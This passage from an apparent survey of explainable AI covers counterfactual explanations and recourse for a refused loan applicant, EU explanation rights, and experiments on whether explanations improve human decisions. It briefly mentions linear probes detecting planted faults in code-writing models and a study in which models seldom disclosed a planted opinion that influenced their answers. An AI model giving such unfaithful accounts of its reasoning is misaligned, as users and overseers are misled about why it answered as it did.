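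A pragmatist who tested the maps on a proxy task with familiar names would have accepted them. With new names, she would have rejected them at once, without any theory of identifiability. But she would have needed a reason to try new names, and the obvious one is a suspicion that the maps had memorised the old ones. Memorisation is a rival explanation that the first test could not exclude, which is Joshi and colleagues' point.

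Their own approach would also have required the experiment with new names. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that perfect but meaningless maps exist, but not whether a particular map will fail on new names, longer sentences or something else. Limiting the search to linear maps would have excluded many bad ones, but nobody has a principled justification for the limit.

The positions differ more when researchers cannot collect the new inputs in advance, as with jailbreaks that nobody has written yet. Past success on proxy tasks then gives limited reassurance. With an identifiability result, researchers at least know what condition has to hold. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that provably recovers concepts such as sentiment and topic if they vary separately in the training texts, but mixes them if they always change together. A developer can look for this problem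 before release, although it is hard to be sure about every concept in a large collection of text.

Joshi and colleagues also accept that different uses require different degrees of identifiability, which a pragmatist would largely accept too. A researcher may need to isolate a single variable to edit one item of knowledge, but may only need to find a group of dimensions that contains the concept to steer a model's tone. In that case, explanations that differ only in how they divide the group are interchangeable.

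## What different users need from an explanation

Researchers can't tell whether two explanations are interchangeable until they know what someone will use them for. In *human-centred design*, the designer first identifies a user, the task that user wants to complete and the decision she has to make, then looks for a method that would help. Many teams choose the method first. They compute Shapley values because the software is easy to install, display the resulting bar chart, and hope that someone finds it useful.

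In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) argues that most people who choose explanation methods rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

### How people explain things to one another

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for evidence that could replace this intuition. One of his main findings is that people ask *contrastive* questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the *foil*, even if they don't mention the foil. In his example, an imaginary program sorts pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", the program's answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks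 why it didn't choose "octopus", the number of legs doesn't distinguish the two animals, so the answer is that the program only classifies arthropods.

People also select which causes to include in an explanation. Any event has a practically endless list of causes, and people pick one or two, with some predictable biases. The program's explanation likewise covers only the legs, although spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings.

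Miller accepts that probabilities matter for whether an explanation is true, but he reports that people find them unsatisfying as explanations. If a lender tells an applicant that most people with her savings fall behind on their payments, she will still want to know why they fall behind.

Finally, explanation is *social*. The explainer chooses what to say based on what she thinks the other person already believes, and the other person can reply with further questions, which a saliency map or a bar chart does not allow. In Miller's dialogue, the user then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and the program refers to the labels in its training data.

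Miller limits his survey to everyday explanations of particular events. A developer who wants to know how a model behaves in general may well prefer probabilities and a long list of causes. The findings also describe what people ask for and accept, and an explanation with these features may still be inaccurate.

### From a question to a method

Designers still need a way to choose an algorithm that suits a user's question. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020; a different Miller) built a *question bank* for this purpose at IBM. They took post-hoc methods from surveys, grouped them by what a user would see, such as a ranking of features, a rule or a similar example, and matched each group to the questions it could answer. Four question types (how, why, why not and what if) came from earlier research that had collected people's questions about context-aware software. Liao and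 colleagues added two about changing or keeping an outcome, and three about a model's input, output and performance. Four other experts reviewed the matches.

A toy lender shows how the bank works. Its model computes

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} + \text{savings}$$

and approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 8, so the lender refuses her. Assume that the average applicant has an income of 4 and savings of 3.

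| Question | Kind of method | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model decide? | Feature weights or rules for the entire model | Income counts double, and the threshold is 10 |
| Why did it refuse her? | Feature scores for one prediction | Compared with the average, income took off 2 points and savings 1 |
| Why did it not approve her, and what would change that? | Counterfactual | An income of 4, or savings of 4, would have been enough |
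| What if her savings were 3? | Rerunning the model with a changed input | She would score 9, and the lender would still refuse her |
| What could change without affecting the result? | Local rule | With the same income, any savings below 4 lead to refusal |
| What are its input, output and performance? | Description of the data and the error rates | For example, how often the model turns away people who would have repaid |

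Liao and colleagues then used the bank in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists, almost all of whom worked on different IBM products, and added questions that came up there. Starting with questions drawn from the available methods is a weakness from the standpoint of human-centred design, because a question that no algorithm could answer was missing until an interviewee raised it. The interviewees also all worked at one company, and they were designers reporting what their users wanted. Liao and colleagues don't claim that the list is complete. It is most useful for checking a method somebody has already chosen, because it shows that a bar chart of feature scores answers "why" but not "what should I change".

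### One refused loan and three users

Suppose the lender gives everybody the same explanation of the refusal, which is that income took off 2 points and savings took off 1.

This explanation is a good start for a *developer*, who wants to know whether the system works as intended. She can compare it with the application form. If the form gives an income of 4, something went wrong before the number reached the model. She can also rerun the model as often as she likes, and she has the time and training to read a long, technical explanation.

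A *regulator* wants to know whether the lender treats groups of people fairly. She learns very little from a single refusal, so she needs many decisions, the error rates and a description of the training data. She may even need a different kind of Shapley value than the developer does, because conditional Shapley values can reveal that a model uses postcodes as a proxy for ethnicity.

The *applicant* has to decide whether to accept the refusal, contest it or try again later, and a comparison with the average doesn't help her do that. If the lender has recorded her savings as 2 but she has 4, her score should be 10 and she should contest the decision. If the record is correct, she needs to know what would have to change. The explanation also depends on her foil, so the same refusal can have more than one true explanation. She lost the loan because of her income if the foil is a neighbour with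 the same savings and an income of 4, but because of her savings if it is a colleague with the same income and savings of 4.

### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues proposed *counterfactual explanations* for people like the loan applicant. Such an explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision, for example "with an income of 4, you would have received the loan". They wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The lender can compute it without publishing the model, and the applicant doesn't need to know what a model is.

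To find the change, they search for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's actual data, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the output she wants. The first term is small when the model's output for the altered input is close to $y'$, the second is small when the altered input is close to $x$, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

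Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance $d$. If $d is the sum of the changes, raising income by 1 is better than raising savings by 2. But if one unit of income is €10,000 a year and one unit of savings is €2,000, the applicant needs either €10,000 more income or €4,000 more savings, and savings are the smaller change in euros. Wachter and colleagues avoid this dependence on units by dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies in the data. This makes features comparable, but it doesn't measure how hard a change is for a particular person. Savings may vary a lot between applicants and still be almost impossible to raise for someone with three children.

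The nearest approved point, by straight-line distance in the original units, is an income of 3.8 and savings of 2.4, which gives a score of exactly 10. The applicant learns from this explanation that both income and savings would change, but not whether she has to make both changes herself.

### Recourse

Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that a counterfactual explanation is not enough for an applicant who wants recourse against a decision, because it describes a situation she has to reach but not how her actions would get her there.

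Suppose that each extra unit of income also adds half a unit to her savings, because she puts some of the money aside. If she raises her income by $\Delta$, she will get the loan when

$$2(3 + \Delta) + (2 + 0.5\,\Delta) \ge 10,$$

which means $\Delta \ge 0.8$. A lender that changes only the income field in its model will tell her that she needs 1. With a raise of 0.8 she ends up at an income of 3.8 and savings of 2.4, the same point as before, but she has only had to do one thing. In this case, the simpler advice asks for more than necessary.

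The simpler advice can also fail. If she earns more by working longer hours and has to pay for childcare, each extra unit of income might reduce her savings by half a unit. A raise of 1 then gives her a score of $8 + 1.5 = 9.5$, and the lender refuses her again even though she followed its advice. She would have needed a raise of about 1.33.

Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the easiest *intervention* that leads to approval once its effects on the other features are included. This is the counterfactual calculation from the breakfast example, applied to a person's finances. It requires a structural causal model of those finances, which can't be obtained from the lender's network. Even a model that is right on average may be wrong about this applicant. If she saves only a fifth of each extra unit of income, a raise of 0.8 takes her to 9.76, just short of the threshold. When a lender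 doesn't know how an applicant's savings will respond, the cautious advice is to raise income by 1 and not let savings fall. This is a larger raise than the optimal advice requires, but it works whether or not she saves any of it.

Two further conditions apply to the lender. It must not replace the model before she applies again, or must at least honour its earlier advice. Following the advice should improve her ability to repay as well as her score. If she borrows 2 units from a relative for a week, her savings rise to 4 and the model approves her, but she is no better able to repay the loan.

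### Legal rights to an explanation

In the European Union, the applicant may have a legal right to some of this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what this means in practice in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. After years of litigation, a Vienna court asked an expert what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value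 she received for each factor, and the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

The judges in Luxembourg instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can express their view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse giving no explanation. For credit profiles, the judges said that a national court could accept information on how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But it covers changes to the data, so a lender could satisfy it with "an income of 4" without working out whether 0.8 more is enough.

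The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The judges ruled that a company that relies on trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. They also found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. As a result, CK gets a short account she can act on, and an official can examine the formula.

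This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender does not necessarily avoid it by buying scores from another company. The Court had already held in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

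*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also help someone whose application a bank employee rejected on the basis of a score. But a lender could explain what part the score played without saying much about how the model computed it.

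The start date of this right is hard to establish. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change Article 86 or give it a date of its own. Under the amended *Article 113*, everything without a special date applies from 2 August 2026, so on a plain reading the right already exists.

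But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III. A lender could argue that until then, no system falls under Article 86. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If this exemption extends to Article 86, as its wording suggests, an applicant refused by a private lender's older system may have no claim under the Act even in 2028. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for her request.

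### Whether fitting explanations to users makes them less accurate

One objection to designing explanations around users is that designers will end up with whatever users like to hear. The field guide by Ras and colleagues came close to this when it described a trustworthy rationale as one that resembles the user's own thinking. In CK's case, for example, "equal weighting" was short and easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that what the agency had told her was contrary to the facts.

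The objection is right about designers who measure success by satisfaction, but it is weaker against those who start from a task, because a false explanation usually makes the task harder. The applicant who raises her income to 4 will find out whether the lender told her the truth. A counterfactual explanation is also easier to test than most saliency maps, since anyone with access to the model can enter the changed data and see the result. The user's question determines which facts about the model to report, but someone with access to the model still has to check that the explanation is true. Finding out whether the explanation helps people make better decisions requires experiments.

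Selection is the harder problem. Imagine a second lender that uses the same formula but takes off 2 points for certain postcodes. An applicant from one of them has an income of 4 and savings of 2, so she scores 8 instead of 10. There are at least two true counterfactual explanations:

- With an income of 5, she would have received the loan.
- With a different postcode, she would have received the loan.

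A lender that sends her only the first statement tells her nothing false and gives her the advice she can act on more easily, but it hides the fact she would need to complain about discrimination. She is unlikely to suspect that anything is missing because, as Miller found, people expect explainers to be selective. Faithfulness tests on the first statement would not reveal the omission either, because the statement would pass them.

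One remedy is to let the applicant choose the contrast. If she can ask whether a different postcode would have changed the result, the lender has to answer or openly refuse, but she has to think of the question first. A regulator with access to the entire model does not depend on what the lender selects, which is a reason not to replace the regulator's longer explanation with the applicant's short one.

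### Language models and mechanistic findings

A language model can do everything Miller found people do when they explain things. A user can ask it why it recommended one treatment over another, get an answer to exactly that contrast with two or three causes, and ask as many follow-up questions as she wants. This makes its explanations risky for laypeople, because a conversational interface makes an explanation easier to use but not more faithful. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, models rarely mentioned the planted expert opinion when they explained their answers.

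The same user can answer some "what if" questions by experiment, without trusting the model's account of itself. If she suspects that a sentence in her prompt influenced the answer, she can delete it and ask again in a new conversation. She should do this several times, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. An interface could do this for her by rerunning the model on edited prompts and reporting how often the answer changed.

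It is less clear who would use findings about a model's internal parts. Anthropic's attribution graph for the question about Dallas is an example. A user who wants to know whether "Austin" is the right capital would do better to look it up. A developer could get more from such a graph if the answer were wrong, because the graph might show whether the model had picked the wrong state or the wrong capital. But the method worked well on only a minority of prompts, even for the researchers who developed it.

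Auditors may not need this kind of explanation. The linear probes that detected planted faults in code-writing models could serve as an alarm, which an auditor can act on without understanding the mechanism behind it. In those experiments, however, the researchers already knew which fault to look for. Pragmatic interpretability is closer to human-centred design because its supporters choose the task before the method, but so far mostly researchers have carried out these tasks.

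A person affected by a decision would need a mechanistic finding translated into a statement about her own case. A lender that used a language model to read loan applications could not meet the standard in CK's case by sending an applicant the model's attribution graph, for the same reason that the credit agency could not just send CK its formula.

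## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Suppose a bank employee decides on loans with the help of a model that recommends "approve" or "refuse". Even a faithful explanation that answers her question may not improve her decisions. To do that, it has to help her tell the model's right recommendations from its wrong ones.

### Simulatability, appropriate reliance and complementary performance

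*Simulatability* is the degree to which a person can predict a model's output for a given input. It measures how well the person understands the model, but not whether they notice its mistakes, because they can correctly predict an output without realising that it is wrong.

*Appropriate reliance* means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If a person does this well enough, they and the model achieve *complementary performance*, which means they make better decisions together than either would alone.

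Take 100 applications with a yes-or-no answer. The model is right on 80 of them, and the employee alone would be right on 70. With only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, so the number of correct decisions is

$$80 + (\text{wrong recommendations rejected}) - (\text{right recommendations rejected}).$$

Now suppose that the bank adds an explanation that only makes the advice more convincing, so that she rejects fewer recommendations of both kinds:

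| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee alone | – | – | 70 |
| Model alone | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Both, without an explanation | 10 | 5 | 85 |
| Both, with the convincing explanation | 2 | 1 | 81 |

With the explanation, the employee makes four fewer correct decisions than she does with the recommendations alone. But a researcher who compared her 81 correct decisions only with the 70 she makes without the model would report a large improvement. The employee might also say that she trusts the model more, since she now accepts 97 of its recommendations instead of 85. To detect the drop in correct decisions, the researcher needs a group of employees who get the same recommendations without the explanation.

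### Experiments before language models

People who understand a model better may still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, but only some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features.

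In the first experiment, of 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula and were told the model used eight features. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

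To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued the two extra ones at $700,000. Participants who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

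Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Their other two experiments fit this idea. In one, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those shown the formula did no worse than the rest. In the last experiment, with 800 people, those shown the formula again did worse, unless a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms.

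Other experiments had seemed more favourable to explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the model in them was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people guessing others' income category were right 65% of the time on their own and 73% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. In such cases, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, even if it tells them nothing useful.

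Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, so they achieved complementary performance without any explanation. When the researchers also highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations also made no significant difference on the other two tasks.

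These averages combine two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. Explanations for the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes themselves. The researchers also tried explanations prepared by a person, and tried showing evidence for the two most likely answers, either always or only when the model was unsure. None of these was significantly better than showing only the model's recommendation and confidence.

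One possible reason is that people don't examine each explanation, but treat the presence of one as a sign that the system is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change this with *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting a quick decision so that people think about it. In their experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. The forcing designs made participants choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The figures show how often participants identified the right ingredient:

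| | All meals | Meals on which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong, although participants still did worse on these meals than people without AI. It did not help overall, which suggests that participants also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. They rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by a satisfaction survey could easily pick a poor one.

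Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each difference with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average of one group} - \text{average of the other}}{\text{standard deviation of individual results}}.$$

People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Explanations may still help in some cases, because the effects of good and bad ones may cancel out, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. But the result agrees with the direct comparisons by Bansal and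 colleagues.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). In one experiment Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. With the same set-up for fake hotel reviews, the combination reached 69%, which was better than people alone (55%) but worse than the AI alone (73%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

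### Explanations written by language models

The models in these experiments were mostly small classifiers or simulations, and the explanations were highlighted words or short lists of numbers. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, even a wrong one. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

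Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who could not easily check the answers. Their participants were high-school graduates who judged a language model's solutions to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each person saw four right and four wrong solutions:

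| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |

A *reasoning trace* is the text that some language models produce before they answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures only weakly support this. People who read a trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers more often when they read one-sided arguments (by 4 points) and less often when they read arguments both for and against (by 7 points). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could account for either difference.

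Participants rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the traces. But a different model had written the arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have been a record of how the AI reached it. Participants were judging how plausible the explanations seemed, as people do with saliency maps.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In their study, 27 people answered visual puzzles three times, first without help, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, either text from a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after people saw the AI's answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Only their confidence rose at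 that last stage, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In a larger study of 100 people with the same kind of puzzle, none of the explanations significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

Their third study is the clearest exception to the pattern. Eighty people answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the selected questions. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people who also saw its explanations. The explanations helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who read them accepted 89% of its right answers instead of 63%, and when it was wrong, they found the right answer in 48% of cases instead of 28%. The advantage was significant even with only 20 people in each group. However, the study had no group without AI, so it can't establish complementary performance.

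Explanations by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less. They were at most two sentences long and may have left out steps a reader needs to check the argument. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can follow a longer argument and check it for flaws.

The older pattern has mostly held across many studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). They did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$), based on the 171 results that also included a test of the AI alone.

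Explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people alone, which was not the case in 2024. This is only partly encouraging, because the convincing explanation in the loan example also does well on this measure. Vaccaro and colleagues report no such advantage over the better of the person or the AI alone, and they treat all these comparisons between kinds of study as exploratory.

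There is less evidence about experts. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited from crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did, but in the 2024 analysis the type of participant made no significant difference. The other participants include students as well as professionals, so neither result shows how well a doctor or a loan officer uses an explanation. Experts may notice mistakes that laypeople would miss, but they may also overrule the AI too often when it is more accurate than they are.

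### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most research on explainable AI does not test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read these 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of all the papers in the search.

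The true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues' search missed papers that mention their user study only in the main text, and they cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences that found one in five had tested on users. They reply that even if the true count were ten times theirs, the share would be only 7%. Their closer reading provides stronger evidence. Of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts contained such terms, 109 had no human evaluation.

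Many of the evaluations that did take place were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked people only whether they found an explanation "explainable", or had them compare it with an alternative that was obviously worse.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of why explanations so often fail. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that they can use it to verify the model's answer, and that an account of how the model reached the answer is not enough.

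If a model classifies 8,051 as not prime and explains that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, although finding the two factors would have taken much longer. It doesn't matter how the model found them. By contrast, if a model predicts that an applicant will not repay her loan and highlights her low savings, a bank employee can check the savings but not the prediction. Fok and Weld think that most tasks are like the loan prediction, and that no method of explanation can make their answers easy to verify.

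The theory fits much of the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against documents. Those who saw relevant passages from the document were as accurate as those who had the full text, and faster. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Readers could use a passage to check the answer, but they would have had to check the explanation too. The success of explanations on the LSAT questions also fits the theory, if readers could test the arguments against the question. But that study wasn't designed to test the theory, and it is easy to read verifiability into a result afterwards.

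Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways to judge reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the advice was right, and *strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person could expect to do better by following the advice. If a model is right 95% of the time on cases like this one and the employee 70%, she should normally follow it. She will accept some wrong recommendations as a result, and a researcher who looks only at outcomes will count each of them as inappropriate reliance.

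### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023), who also surveyed how people explain things to one another, proposes a larger change called *evaluative AI*. A person considers the possible answers herself, and the system shows her the evidence for and against each one instead of recommending an answer and then defending it.

One way to compute this evidence is the *weight of evidence*, which compares how likely an observation $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true and if it is false:

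$$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border. An irregular border then has a weight of $\ln(0.6/0.2) \approx 1.10$ in favour of melanoma. If 20% of melanomas and 50% of harmless moles have an even colour, an even colour has a weight of $\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.92$, which counts against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows doctors evidence of this kind for different skin cancer diagnoses.

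The doctor still has to combine the evidence correctly. For a mole with both features, the weights add up to 0.18, slightly in favour of melanoma, provided that the two features occur independently within each group. But if only 1 in 100 moles is a melanoma, the two features raise the probability only from 1% to about 1.2%. A doctor who looked at the weights but ignored how rare melanoma is could badly overestimate the danger.

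Early results are encouraging. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who saw weights of evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw its recommendation, though they were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right. Two other studies tested weaker versions of the idea, because participants still saw the AI's answer. Palod and colleagues also showed them arguments for and against an answer. Bansal and colleagues showed them evidence for two answers, which did not raise accuracy.

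Weighing evidence takes effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It considers evaluative AI better suited to important decisions for which experts have time. Miller agrees that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. Withholding a very accurate model's recommendation may also do more harm than good. If the model in the loan example were right on 98 of the 100 applications, the employee could correct at most two errors, and she would make the results worse if she also rejected three right recommendations.

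Dividing the work between people and AI may sometimes be better than giving explanations. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on their visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if a simple rule had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI rated it far above the next best, and had otherwise kept the person's own answer. People who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves were 60.5% accurate. The researchers made this calculation after the experiment, so the rule still needs testing on new cases. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results in both comparisons.

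### Real tasks and real stakes

Errors are more common in laboratory experiments than in most workplaces. Half of the answers that Palod and colleagues showed participants were wrong, as were 40% of those in the group comparisons by Cohen and colleagues. This is a sensible way to collect enough mistakes to study, but people who see an error every few minutes may be more alert than those who see one a week. An employee whose model is wrong in 2% of cases would see about ten errors in 500 decisions.

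The stakes in these experiments are also small. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues could earn 25 cents for each correct judgement, and the session lasted about 20 minutes. An employee who uses a model for years may learn where it tends to fail, or may stop checking it. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the experiments they combined provide little evidence about such long-term effects.

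A more realistic study would randomly assign a bank's employees to see recommendations with or without explanations, and compare their decisions on real applications. But the bank would never find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers could use old applications with known outcomes, but these would come only from people the bank approved. A hospital that later checks each diagnosis by biopsy would suit this experiment better.

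### Explanations for other purposes

One can reasonably argue that many explanations have a different purpose, so better decisions are the wrong test. The study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is a good example. Seeing the formula did not help participants notice the model's mistake. But the researchers could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the apartment to produce that mistake. A developer who reads a model this way, with time to look for its weaknesses, is in a very different position from someone who has to judge one apartment after another.

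The reply is even stronger for people affected by a decision. When a mobile phone company refused CK a contract, she had a legal right to an explanation that would let her contest the decision. The credit agency could not have refused her request on the grounds that explanations didn't make anyone more accurate in experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also mention judicial decisions, where policymakers may want to be sure that a model doesn't use race or a proxy for it.

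Explanations that serve a different purpose still need testing, but with a different experiment. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how many developers find it. They can give people refusals based on partly incorrect records and see who notices the error and contests the decision. They can also hide a penalty for certain postcodes in some models and see whether auditors discover it. Professionals would not necessarily pass these tests. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether the models were ready for use.

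## Adding interpretability to the training objective

An ordinary training objective scores only a network's outputs, so it cannot tell whether the network recognises horses by their shape or by a copyright watermark. Researchers who care how a network reaches its answers can add a second term:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{interpretability penalty}.$$

The penalty falls as the network gains a property that should make it easier to understand, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the task loss. If a network has to predict named concepts such as whiskers before it labels a picture "cat", for example, the penalty can be its error in predicting those concepts. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* penalises disagreement between explainers.

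### How much the penalty should count

Suppose that one horse classifier uses the watermark and another ignores it, with these invented losses:

| | Task loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the watermark | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| Ignores the watermark | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.341 | 0.350 |

At $\lambda = 0.05$ the watermark classifier has the lower total, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the other one does. The totals are equal when $0.30 + 0.40\lambda = 0.34 + 0.02\lambda$, or $\lambda \approx 0.105$. A researcher who chose 0.1 would still get a classifier that relies on watermarks, and she might not notice, because the objective included the penalty and training ran without problems.

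The more interpretable classifier has a higher task loss, 0.34, but it may not be worse in practice. The watermark lowers the loss only because it often appears on horse pictures in the training data. On new pictures without watermarks, the classifier that ignores them could easily be more accurate.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used a penalty that suits the watermark problem. An expert marks the parts of a training input that should not matter, and the penalty is large if the output is sensitive to them:

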